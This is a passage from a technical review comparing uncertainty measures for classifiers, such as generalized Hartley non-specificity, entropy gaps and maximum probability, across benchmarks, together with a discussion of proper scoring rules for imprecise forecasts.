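If two methods train different networks, it is unclear whether the better one has a better uncertainty measure or a better classifier. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by computing all their measures from the same predictions. They used six types of network that give several predictions per image: ensembles of five separately trained networks, three less computationally demanding variants with four members inside one network, and two approximate Bayesian methods sampled ten times. They trained each type ten times.

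Wang and colleagues treat the predictions for an image as equally likely, which gives a distribution over probability vectors. They score this distribution by mutual information, by the variance of each label's probability, or by the *Wasserstein distance*, which here sums the distances of the predictions from the closest single probability vector. They also use class-wise intervals to turn the same predictions into a credal set, which they score by GH, by upper minus lower entropy, or by the maximum mean imprecision. The 14 benchmarks consist of six abstention tasks and eight tasks with unfamiliar images, and cover photographs, clothing, house numbers, ships, and microscope images of lymph nodes.

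The measures performed almost equally well on abstention. For CIFAR-10, the average AUARC was 98.23% for the Wasserstein distance, 98.22% for GH, 98.07% for mutual information and 97.64% for the entropy gap. Wang and colleagues also ran a significance test on every pair of measures for each type of network, scoring 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. With six network types and five other measures to compare against, the highest possible total is 30. The Wasserstein distance had the highest total on all six abstention tasks. On CIFAR-10, it scored 28 and GH scored 20. These totals exaggerate how much the choice of measure matters, because the test detects differences that recur across ten runs even if they are only a hundredth of a point.

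GH beat mutual information and the entropy gap on every abstention task, and an example suggests why. Suppose two networks give "yes" probabilities of 0 and 0.10 on one question, and 0.40 and 0.60 on another. An error is far more likely on the second question.

| Measure (bits) | Predictions 0 and 0.10 | Predictions 0.40 and 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| GH | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mutual information | 0.052 | 0.029 |
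| Upper minus lower entropy | 0.469 | 0.029 |

Mutual information and the entropy gap both rank the near-certain question first, because entropy changes quickly near probabilities of 0 and 1 and slowly around one half. GH depends only on the width of the probability interval and ranks the questions correctly.

The measures differed more on unfamiliar images. The next table gives the average AUROC, in percent, over the six types of network.

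| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | GH | Wasserstein distance | Mutual information | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Ships from other collections | 88.56 | 88.22 | 86.94 | 85.16 |
| Ships | The same ships with noise, frost or fog | 85.61 | 85.12 | 82.50 | 79.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 83.03 | 81.74 | 76.57 | 77.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clothing | 88.01 | 87.31 | 86.39 | 87.44 |
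| Clothing | House numbers | 94.14 | 93.23 | 91.48 | 92.15 |
| Clothing | CIFAR-10 | 91.73 | 91.26 | 90.74 | 93.06 |
| House numbers | Clothing | 97.41 | 97.04 | 97.04 | 96.49 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 98.06 | 97.69 | 97.65 | 96.53 |

GH has the highest average on seven of the eight tasks. The entropy gap has the highest on the other, where networks are trained on clothing and tested on CIFAR-10, so the best measure depends on the data. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither sets nor distributions are better in general, because the result depends on the measure used with them. GH leads among the credal measures and the entropy gap usually comes last, although both are computed from the same credal set.

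Whether the measure or the type of network affects performance more depends on the task. For distinguishing CIFAR-10 from house numbers, replacing mutual information with GH in the ordinary ensembles raises the AUROC from 78.2% to 84.5%, while the six types of network differ by only about four points under GH. For distinguishing ships from ships in other collections, GH scores 94.0% with one of the ensembles that need less computation and 75.2% with one of the Bayesian methods, a gap of almost 19 points. Changing the measure within that ensemble shifts the score by about two points.

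The study does not include maximum probability or the entropy of the averaged prediction. It shows that GH is a good way to measure disagreement between networks, but not that measuring disagreement beats these ordinary scores. Part of GH's success on abstention may also come from its resemblance to maximum probability. A network with two classes computes a number z and outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^−z). If two networks compute z = −0.5 and z = 0.5 for one image, their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, and GH is 0.245 bits. If they compute 2.5 and 3.5 for another image, their probabilities are 0.92 and 0.97, and GH is 0.047 bits. The difference in z is the same for both images, but GH is about five times as high for the image with the more even prediction.

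### Tabular data and distance measures

González-García and colleagues compared GH with three other scores, two of which are closer to the chance of error. The first is the worst-case chance of error, which is one minus the largest lower probability of any class. The second is the smallest value of one minus the maximum class probability across all distributions in the credal set. For the three classifiers of cat, dog and fox, the first score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the second is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, where 0.7 comes from the most confident classifier. The third score is half the diameter of the credal set, which, like GH, measures ignorance.

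They trained ten random forests with randomly chosen settings on each of 64 tabular data sets. The forests voted on the answer, and their ten predictions formed the credal set. All the measures ranked the same answers, so any difference between their results comes from the formulas. The table shows averages over the 59 data sets with at most ten classes. It gives the area under the curve, the share of steps along the curve at which accuracy does not fall as the forests decline more answers, and the time needed to score a test set.

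| Measure | AUARC (%) | Steps without a fall (%) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower entropy | 89.2 | 77.6 | 0.001 |
| Smallest chance of error | 89.2 | 77.6 | 0.323 |
| Worst-case chance of error | 88.6 | 73.2 | 0.001 |
| Upper entropy | 88.4 | 73.0 | 9.290 |
| GH | 87.1 | 65.9 | 8.725 |
| Half the diameter | 86.8 | 64.6 | 0.004 |
| Upper entropy minus GH | 83.8 | 52.4 | 18.054 |
| Upper minus lower entropy | 79.5 | 46.7 | 9.291 |

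The two scores that describe chance rank first, followed by the measures of total uncertainty, the measures of ignorance, and then the remainders. GH beats the entropy gap, as it did with neural networks, here by 7.6 points, but it trails the smallest chance of error by 2.1. The smallest chance of error is closely related to maximum probability, since it is one minus the maximum probability of the most confident distribution.

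The areas vary widely between data sets, with a standard deviation of 11.5 points for GH, mostly because some data sets are much harder than others. A gap of two points could still be consistent across data sets, since all the measures were tested on the same data, but the averages alone can't show that. GH's 0.3-point lead over the diameter is too small to matter, and the diameter takes a two-thousandth of the time to compute. González-García and colleagues left GH out for the five data sets with more than ten classes because it takes too long to compute. On these, lower entropy again beat the diameter, by 92.9% to 89.8%.

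They also built credal sets for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from ten ready-made networks with different architectures. The distance measures often had areas under the curve as large as or larger than those of the older entropy and Hartley measures. Further tests used images of clothing and house numbers, a large image network, and credal sets made from all models that fit the training data well enough. The remainders again tended to rank errors less well than the measures defined directly.

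### Against maximum probability

Neither of these studies tested the maximum probability of the averaged prediction. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* compares GH with maximum probability directly, although it uses a different GH, computed from conformal p-values. All the scores come from a single fixed network, so extra models cannot explain a gain. For the same reason, this GH cannot measure disagreement between models, and instead reorganises the probabilities that the network already gave.

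The main experiments use the simplest conformal score, one minus the probability of the label, so a label's p-value is roughly the share of calibration images whose true label received no more probability than that label did. Suppose two photographs both have a maximum probability of 0.5, but one has a single rival class at 0.5 and the other has 100 rivals at 0.005 each. If 30% of the calibration images gave their true label at most 0.5, and 3% gave it at most 0.005, GH is 0.30 bits for the first photograph and 0.20 for the second. Entropy ranks them in the opposite order, at 1 bit and 4.32 bits, and maximum probability ranks them equally. GH thus gives more weight to one strong rival than to many unlikely classes.

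The abstention experiment used 5,000 labelled calibration images (2,677 for Caltech-101, a set of object photographs) and 1,000 test images, and repeated the random split ten times. Its curves run from 0 to 90% rejection. The experiment on unfamiliar images used a network trained on CIFAR-10. All values are percentages.

| Task | GH | Maximum probability | Entropy | Second-largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
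| **AUARC** | | | | |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.31 | 87.28 | 87.31 | 86.29 |
| Caltech-101 | 97.82 | 96.73 | 95.10 | 97.68 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 85.14 | 85.30 | 85.05 | 83.46 |
| ImageNetV2 | 88.07 | 86.88 | 85.14 | 86.17 |
| **AUROC** | | | | |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 86.24 | 85.51 | 85.74 | 85.36 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 60.08 | 59.89 | 59.90 | 60.13 |
| Clothing | 95.72 | 94.08 | 94.83 | 92.81 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 68.93 | 68.55 | 68.63 | 68.60 |

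For abstention, GH is clearly better than maximum probability on ImageNetV2 and Caltech-101, equal on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on Tiny ImageNet. Over the ten ImageNetV2 splits, GH led the best of the three ordinary scores by 1.196 points, with a standard error of 0.071, so the gain is solid for the network tested. On Caltech-101, most of GH's advantage disappears when it is compared with the second-largest probability, which it beats by 0.135 points. Entropy does worst on that data set, which would fit a network that spreads small probabilities over many classes even when it is right.

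If maximum probability were exactly the chance of a correct answer, no other score could do better at deciding when to abstain. The gain on ImageNetV2 therefore shows that this network's probabilities were inaccurate. GH also had an advantage because it used 5,000 labelled images from ImageNetV2, while the ordinary scores used the network's raw probabilities. Correcting the probabilities with the same labelled images before taking the maximum would make the comparison fairer.

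The gain also depends on the conformal score. *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* repeats the abstention tests with three other scores, APS, RAPS and SAPS. APS adds up the probabilities of the classes ranked above a label, and the other two modify this sum to discourage large prediction sets. With all three, maximum probability had a higher average AUARC than GH and four related measures on all seven combinations of data set and network. Maximum probability also had a higher AUROC for separating errors from correct answers.

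The choice of conformal score affects whether GH or Yager's complement does better. GH was better with the simplest score on the five combinations with at least 100 classes, but with APS, Yager's complement was better on all seven combinations, even though it barely distinguishes large sets from very large ones. A developer would need labelled test images to choose a pair of score and measure, and could use the same images to check whether either measure beats maximum probability.

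On unfamiliar images, GH beat maximum probability on all four tasks in the table, by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Scores near 60% are reasonable for CIFAR-10.1 because it contains new photographs of the same ten classes, and a classifier should find most of them familiar. On clothing, the sum of all p-values except the largest scored 96.71%, better than GH. With APS and RAPS, at least one of the conformal measures beat maximum probability on four of six tasks, but with SAPS none did.

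GH outperformed the size of the prediction set at every fixed error level tested, for both abstention and detecting unfamiliar images. Set size is a weak baseline because it takes few values and produces many ties. At an error level of 10%, the AUROC of set size on the unfamiliar images was exactly 50%, as happens when every set has the same size. All these results come from one trained network per combination, so the standard errors reflect variation across data splits but not across training runs. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the type of network sometimes mattered far more than the measure.

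### Whole methods compared

The value of GH also depends on where the credal set or the masses come from. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package *probly* to compare complete methods, each with its own way of representing and measuring uncertainty. They used ImageNet photographs, one network design and three training runs per method.

To decide when to abstain, Hofman and colleagues ranked answers by total uncertainty wherever a method defined it. An ordinary single network was hard to beat, and evidential networks did worse. The methods that did better included some that output credal sets and some that output distributions over probability vectors. Hofman and colleagues infer that how a method builds its ensemble matters more than which representation it uses.

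Each method's epistemic uncertainty was used to detect unfamiliar images. The images furthest from the training data were textures and photographs of plants and animals. On these images, the single network did clearly worse than ordinary ensembles and a method that builds credal sets from well-fitting models, while evidential networks were again among the worst.

This result is relevant to GH, although the benchmark does not isolate the effect of the formula. Within one task, GH from an evidential network ranks images exactly by their total evidence, so the ranking can only be as good as the evidence counts. An ensemble gives GH better inputs, but ensembles also classify more accurately than single networks, so a high AUARC for an ensemble with GH does not show that GH helped.

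Hofman and colleagues separated the effect of classifying better from the effect of choosing better images in *active learning*, where a model repeatedly chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. On CIFAR-10, each model started with 1,000 labelled images and chose 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. Ensembles did clearly better than a single network that chose images by *margin*, the gap between its two largest probabilities. But ensembles given random images matched that single network, so most of the ensembles' advantage came from better classification.

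On two tabular data sets, no method beat a single network that chose examples by margin, and most did not beat the same network choosing at random. Within each method, choosing examples by total uncertainty worked better than choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. Hofman and colleagues suggest that this is because aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are especially useful. The gap between the two was smaller on CIFAR-10, whose images have less ambiguous labels. These results agree with the labelling tests by Paplhám and colleagues, and they weaken the case for using GH to choose examples without also measuring aleatoric uncertainty.

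## Non-specificity as a penalty when whole models are scored

Developers usually choose between classifiers by accuracy, which ignores how much belief a model leaves undivided. Manchingal and colleagues proposed a score that adds GH to a measure of error as a penalty. The score lets developers use one scale to compare ordinary networks, ensembles and networks that output masses. *Epistemic Deep Learning* uses the same score to choose between models.

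### Distance from the truth plus λ times GH

The method first turns each prediction into a credal set, which for an ordinary network contains a single distribution. The score of one prediction is

E = (distance from the true label to the nearest point of the credal set) + λ × GH,

and a model's score is the average of E over the test set, with lower values being better. GH is in nats here, so its maximum for K classes is ln K, or 2.303 for ten. The user chooses the weight λ, which has nothing to do with the λ in the training loss of evidential networks.

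The distance is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The true label y counts as a distribution that gives y probability 1, and its divergence from a forecast P is −ln P(y). The nearest point of the credal set is therefore a distribution that gives y its upper probability. For a belief function, the upper probability is the plausibility, so

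E = −ln Pl(y) + λ × GH.

For a single distribution, GH is 0 and E is −ln p(y), the logarithmic loss that developers use to train most classifiers.

The photograph has a GH of 0.428 nats. With λ = 1, its score is 0.428 if the animal is a cat, 1.121 if it is a dog and 2.037 if it is a fox. The pignistic distribution alone would score 0.333, 1.529 and 2.708 respectively. Leaving belief undivided therefore gives a worse score than the pignistic distribution if the animal is a cat, the favoured class, but a better score if it is a dog or a fox.

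Manchingal and colleagues defend their use of the nearest point by considering the alternatives. If they measured the distance from the centre of the credal set, an ordinary network that predicted that centre would have the same distance and no penalty, so it would always win. Using the farthest point would score each model by its worst candidate distribution. Using the nearest point avoids both problems but scores each model by its best candidate, chosen after the label is known. Suppose the three classifiers in the earlier ensemble give dog probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1, and the animal is a dog. The distance is then −ln 0.4, as if the user had known which classifier to trust. The vacuous prediction always has a distance of 0, so only the GH penalty keeps it from winning.

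### Results on CIFAR-10

The next table gives results for ten models on CIFAR-10. The last row, calculated from the formula, gives the score a program would get if it ignored the image and always gave the vacuous prediction.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Distance | GH (nats) | E, λ = 0.1 | E, λ = 0.5 | E, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 15 networks | 93.77 | 0.031 | 0.385 | 0.069 | 0.223 | 0.415 |
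| Network with interval outputs | 88.36 | 0.058 | 0.596 | 0.117 | 0.356 | 0.654 |
| Evidential deep learning | 59.13 | 0.002 | 2.267 | 0.229 | 1.135 | 2.270 |
| Bayesian network, 100 samples | 89.24 | 0.243 | 0.166 | 0.259 | 0.326 | 0.409 |
| Tong and colleagues' classifier | 83.50 | 0.193 | 1.609 | 0.354 | 0.998 | 1.802 |
| Random-set network | 92.99 | 0.398 | 0.009 | 0.399 | 0.403 | 0.407 |
| Same ensemble, averaged | 93.77 | 0.195 | 0 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
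| Single network that also checks for unfamiliar inputs | 91.34 | 0.309 | 0 | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.309 |
| Same Bayesian network, averaged | 89.24 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.420 |
| Ordinary network | 90.25 | 0.481 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| Always the vacuous prediction | – | 0 | 2.303 | 0.230 | 1.151 | 2.303 |

With λ = 0.1, evidential deep learning ranks third of the six set-valued models although it misclassifies two images in five, while the random-set network ranks last despite 93% accuracy. The evidential network's GH is close to the maximum, largely because of how the method samples from the Dirichlet distribution. The network scores 0.229, almost the same as the 0.230 of the program that ignores the image. That program would score better than both the random-set network and the ordinary network.

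The problem is worse with the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. With λ = 0.1, evidential deep learning ranks second of five with an accuracy of 46%, ahead of a Bayesian network with 71%. With λ = 0.2, the vacuous prediction would score 0.921, which is better than the 1.062 of the averaged ensemble, which classifies 74% of the images correctly.

A larger λ changes the order. On CIFAR-10, evidential deep learning falls to last place among the set-valued models at λ = 0.5, and the random-set network rises to first place at λ = 1, where it scores 0.407, against 0.409 for the Bayesian network and 0.415 for the ensemble. These gaps are smaller than the standard error of the random-set network's average score over the 10,000 test images, which is about 0.019, so it is unclear which of the three is best.

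The averaged ensemble beats all six set-valued models at λ = 1, scoring less than half as much as the best of them. It consists of the same 15 networks as the set-valued ensemble and gives the same answers. Averaging improves the ensemble's score whenever λ is above about 0.43, because the credal set's GH penalty then outweighs its shorter distance. On the images that the ensemble classifies correctly, its average score at λ = 1 is 0.306 as a credal set and 0.050 after averaging. The credal set scores better on the ensemble's errors, 2.055 against 2.378, but errors make up only 6% of the test set.

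Manchingal and colleagues want GH to be low for correct predictions and high for errors. The ensemble fits this pattern, averaging 0.306 nats on correct answers and 1.566 on errors. But the formula adds λ × GH in both cases, so higher GH on an error improves the score only if it reduces the distance by more than the added penalty. The random-set network does poorly by the same standard, averaging only 0.076 nats on its errors. Its average distance on those errors is 5.562, which corresponds to a plausibility of about 0.4% for the true class. It still ranks first among the set-valued models at λ = 1.

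The ranking of the models also depends on which distance and which non-specificity measure the formula uses. Manchingal and colleagues replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which reached about 25 in their tests, with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, so a confident error adds at most 0.693 to the score. At λ = 0.1, this moved the random-set network from last to second of the six models. They recommend dividing λ by 25 to compensate for the smaller scale. When they instead kept the Kullback-Leibler divergence and replaced GH with upper minus lower entropy, evidential deep learning ranked first at λ = 0.1. They prefer GH to this entropy gap because the gap stays high even for correct predictions.

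### Who should choose λ?

Manchingal and colleagues leave λ to the user because applications differ in how much indecision they can tolerate. They suggest a low λ, which tolerates high GH, for a system that identifies crop diseases from drone photographs, because it can send doubtful cases to a person. They suggest a high λ for a self-driving car because it has to act at once. They advise users to ask whether the system may abstain, whether precision or accuracy matters more, and what harm a wrong answer or an abstention would do.

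Answering these questions does not give a value for λ. A developer who decides that abstention is acceptable still does not know whether to set λ to 0.1 or 0.5, and evidential deep learning ranks third of the six at 0.1 but last at 0.5. Chow's rule is easier to apply because its only parameter is the loss from abstaining, which a user can estimate.

The examples do not support the advice well either. A farmer who can refer doubtful photographs still wants the system to handle the clear ones, and a model with nearly maximal GH on every image does not help separate the two. The car's software can still act on a credal set by averaging the ensemble's predictions. Manchingal and colleagues illustrate the choice with four models whose distances and GH values match the Bayesian network, ensemble, evidential and random-set rows in the table. With λ = 2, which is meant for the car, the random-set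 network scores best, but the ensemble makes fewer errors and is far less certain when it is wrong.

### Feigned imprecision

A score for forecasts should also give forecasters no reason to misstate what they know. The vacuous prediction for K classes scores λ × ln K whatever the true class is, and the uniform distribution scores ln K. The two tie at λ = 1, so the score does not distinguish someone who knows that a coin is fair from someone who knows nothing about it. The vacuous prediction scores better than the uniform distribution when λ is below 1 and worse when λ is above 1.

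Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin lands heads with probability p. She may report any masses, which give heads an upper probability u and tails an upper probability v. The undivided mass is u + v − 1, so her expected score is

−p ln u − (1 − p) ln v + λ (ln 2)(u + v − 1).

Setting the derivatives with respect to u and v to zero gives

u = p / (λ ln 2) and v = (1 − p) / (λ ln 2),

with 1 as the upper limit for each. If λ is below 1/ln 2, or about 1.443, the two add up to more than 1, and the forecaster's best report leaves mass undivided although she knows the exact probability. From 1.443 upwards, her best report is the truth, and imprecision never pays.

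For a fair coin and λ = 1, the best report puts 0.279 on heads, 0.279 on tails and 0.443 on the pair. It scores 0.634 whichever side lands up, while the true probabilities score 0.693. The next table shows three reports about a coin whose scores are the same for heads and tails.

| λ | 0.5 on heads, 0.5 on tails | 0.279 on each, 0.443 on the pair | All mass on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.347 |
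| 1 | 0.693 | 0.634 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.940 | 1.386 |

For any λ, the report with the best guaranteed score is the same for a forecaster who has examined the coin and one who has not. Both should claim complete ignorance when λ = 0.5, report something neither believes when λ = 1, and claim to know that the coin is fair when λ = 2. No λ therefore leads both forecasters to report what they believe.

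The incentive is large when λ is small. With λ = 0.1, claiming complete ignorance is the best report for any probability of heads between about 0.07 and 0.93. A forecaster who knows the probability is 0.9 expects a score of 0.325 for reporting 0.9 and 0.069 for claiming complete ignorance.

More classes make matters worse. Suppose the forecaster knows the probabilities of all K classes, none of them zero, and moves a small share ε of her mass to the full set, taking it from each class in proportion to its probability. The plausibility of a class with probability p rises by ε(1 − p), which reduces the logarithmic loss by about ε(1 − p)/p when that class is the true one. Averaged over the classes, the reduction is ε(K − 1), while the penalty rises by λ ε ln K. The move therefore pays whenever

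λ < (K − 1) / ln K.

The limit is 1.44 for two classes, 1.82 for three, 3.91 for ten and 21.5 for a hundred. Above it, no other way of leaving mass undivided lowers the expected score either, because the expected score is a convex function of the masses. Manchingal and colleagues used values of λ from 0.1 to 1 in their experiments and up to 2 in their worked example, all below the limit for ten classes. With λ = 2 and ten equally likely classes, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities scores 2.303, but moving 0.106 of the mass to the full set lowers the score to 2.121.

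Manchingal and colleagues use the score only to choose between finished models, but this still favours models that happen to exploit the formula, even if nobody intended to deceive. A developer could also add a final step that shifts some mass to the full set, which would improve a well-calibrated classifier's score without teaching it anything about the images. Manchingal and colleagues plan to study the score as a training loss, and a network trained on it would learn directly to overstate its imprecision.

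### Proper scoring rules and their limits

A score is *proper* if forecasters cannot improve their expected score by reporting something other than what they believe, and *strictly proper* if doing so always makes it worse. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, give the standard example of a weather forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 60% and should report 60%. Under logarithmic loss, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.673 for reporting 60% and higher for any other number, such as 0.778 for 80%.

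Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proved in 2012 that no continuous, real-valued score for imprecise forecasts, expressed as lower and upper probabilities, is strictly proper. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler generalised the result in *Scoring imprecise credences* and extended it to Dempster-Shafer belief functions.

Their proof for a single yes-or-no question uses the fact that an interval forecast has two numbers, while its score, once the answer is known, has only one. Suppose two different intervals got the same score when the answer is yes. A forecaster could then switch to whichever scores at least as well when the answer is no without ever scoring worse, so the score would not be strictly proper. Different intervals must therefore get different scores when the answer is yes. But a continuous function cannot map a two-dimensional region of intervals onto a line without giving two of them the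 same value, because removing three points from a patch of the plane leaves it in one piece, whereas removing three points from a line segment breaks it apart.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler show that a strictly proper score for imprecise forecasts would have to be discontinuous almost everywhere, even if infinite scores are allowed. They propose requiring only that forecasters find their own belief rational, not that they find it better than every other. Together with some mild conditions, this implies that every imprecise forecast gets the same score as some single probability within its range. One such rule gives an interval the score of its midpoint. The forecast for the unexamined coin then scores the same as the forecast for the fair coin, so accuracy gives no reason to report ignorance. Miriam Schoenfield reached a similar conclusion from different assumptions in a 2017 paper.

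The score with the GH penalty fails even the weaker requirement. At λ = 1, someone who knows that a coin is fair can see that another report scores better than hers whichever side comes up, so she cannot regard her own report as rational.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler think that imprecision reflects the quality of the evidence, which is separate from accuracy, so they do not conclude that imprecise beliefs are pointless. In their example, a historian knows that the US president Chester Arthur wore mutton chops, and someone else believes it only because he thinks every nineteenth-century president did. Their beliefs are equally accurate but rest on very different evidence. If Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler are right, a formula that combines error and GH into one number mixes accuracy with quality of evidence, and a test on labelled images can measure only accuracy.

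### Three replies

Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, gives up the search for one score that suits every forecaster. He describes a forecast by the bets the forecaster would accept. A forecaster can err by accepting a bet that loses or by refusing one that would have won, and the score adds up both kinds of error over all possible bets. Someone who knows nothing accepts only bets that cannot lose, and so refuses many winning bets but accepts no losing ones.

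If the two kinds of error count equally, and each is weighted in proportion to the money at stake, the score is strictly proper for ordinary probabilities. If accepted losses weigh more, the best reports become imprecise. Konek's calculation, applied to a coin with accepted losses weighing twice as much, gives a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3 as the best imprecise report centred on even odds. A forecaster whose evidence supports a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would need accepted losses to weigh 1.5 times as much. The weights therefore determine how imprecise the report should be, and someone has to choose them to suit the evidence before scoring starts. Konek aims to find, for every coherent imprecise forecast, a score under which no other report is sure to do better. He makes progress but does not reach this goal.

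Konek also describes a score that resembles the GH penalty and works in practice. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Delphi group collected interval forecasts of cases and deaths from many teams. Its *interval score* is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the true value. With α = 0.2, a forecast of 1,000 to 1,400 cases scores 400 if there are 1,200 cases, and 400 + 10 × 100 = 1,400 if there are 1,500. The group averaged such scores over several values of α and used the results to select and weight the ten best models of the previous 12 weeks. The penalty for width does not encourage false reports because α defines the interval that a team should submit. For α = 0.2, this is the central range that the team expects to contain the true value 80% of the time. In the GH penalty, however, λ does not specify which mass function a classifier with given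 evidence should output.

Singh and colleagues take into account the person who will use the forecast. They argue that the impossibility results arise because a forecaster with a credal set cannot rank the possible reports until someone decides how to resolve the ambiguity. A cautious user might act on the worst case, while another might average the candidate distributions. Singh and colleagues say that Fröhlich and Williamson included the user in 2024 but considered only users who plan for the worst case.

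In the method of Singh and colleagues, the user tells the forecaster only the chances of using each rule, and the score depends on a rule drawn at random. Suppose the forecaster believes that the chance of rain is between 40% and 80%, and the user is equally likely to act on the lower or the upper end. Under the first rule the forecaster judges reports as if the chance were 40%, and under the second as if it were 80%. If a strictly proper score is applied to the selected end, the only best report is 40% to 80%. The impossibility result does not apply because the score depends on the drawn rule as well as the report and the outcome.

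This solves the problem for a human expert who agrees to judge reports by the user's rule. It does not help a developer who compares classifiers on labelled test images, where the labels take the place of the forecaster's beliefs. Suppose a forecast puts the chance of rain between 40% and 80%. If it rains, the logarithmic losses for the two ends average 0.570, while the loss for the midpoint, 60%, is 0.511. If it stays dry, the average is 1.060 and the midpoint's loss is 0.916. Because logarithmic loss is convex, the midpoint's loss is never higher than the average for the two ends, so a single probability always scores better than an interval in a test of this kind.

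### Scoring the answer instead of the forecast

Another approach is to score the answer the user receives. A cautious classifier may answer with a set of classes, such as "cat or dog". The simplest score for such answers is *discounted accuracy*, which gives an answer with s classes 1/s if it contains the true class and 0 otherwise. But this score does not reward caution. For a fair coin toss, "heads or tails" always scores 0.5, while guessing one side scores 0 or 1, which also averages 0.5.

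Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, derive a score from a set of assumptions. One part of the score is objective, and the other depends on how much the user dislikes variable results. A user who prefers a certain 0.5 to an even gamble between 0 and 1 should assign the certain 0.5 a utility above 0.5. Two common settings assign 0.65 and 0.8 to a set of two classes that contains the true one. For a correct set of s classes, the formulas are 1.6/s − 0.6/s² and 2.2/s − 1.2/s², so a correct set of three scores 0.467 and 0.6.

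Unlike λ, the setting has a direct meaning. A user who values a correct pair at 0.65 wants a single answer to a yes-or-no question only when its probability is at least 0.65. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 0.35 for abstaining. With more classes, the best answer under a single probability distribution consists of the most probable classes, as *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification* (2024) notes, so it can be found quickly by sorting the classes by probability.

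The score also works with belief functions. *Cautious classifier ensembles for set-valued decision-making* (2025) combines the probability intervals of several classifiers into a belief function and chooses the answer with the highest lower expected utility. The lower expected utility of an answer A is the belief in A times the value of a correct answer of that size. For the photograph, the next table compares the lower expected utility with the expected utility under pignistic probabilities.

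| Answer | Lower expected utility, pair worth 0.65 | Lower expected utility, pair worth 0.8 | Pignistic, pair worth 0.65 | Pignistic, pair worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.717 | 0.717 |
| cat or dog | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.607 | 0.747 |
| any of the three | 0.467 | 0.6 | 0.467 | 0.6 |

A user who relies on the lower value should answer "cat or dog" in both settings, while one who relies on pignistic probabilities should answer "cat" if a correct pair is worth 0.65. The mass assigned jointly to cat and dog affects the choice through the belief in the pair, and GH is not used.

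A classifier cannot get a high score by giving vague answers. On CIFAR-10, a program that always answers "any of the ten" would score 0.154 or 0.208 per image, depending on the setting. If they named their most probable class each time, the evidential network in the comparison by Manchingal and colleagues would score 0.591 and the random-set network 0.930.

Utility-discounted accuracy does not measure how well a model represents its own ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who has never examined it should both answer "heads or tails". But a developer can compute the score for any classifier, including an ordinary network, to check whether assigning mass to larger sets gives more useful answers than plain probabilities do.
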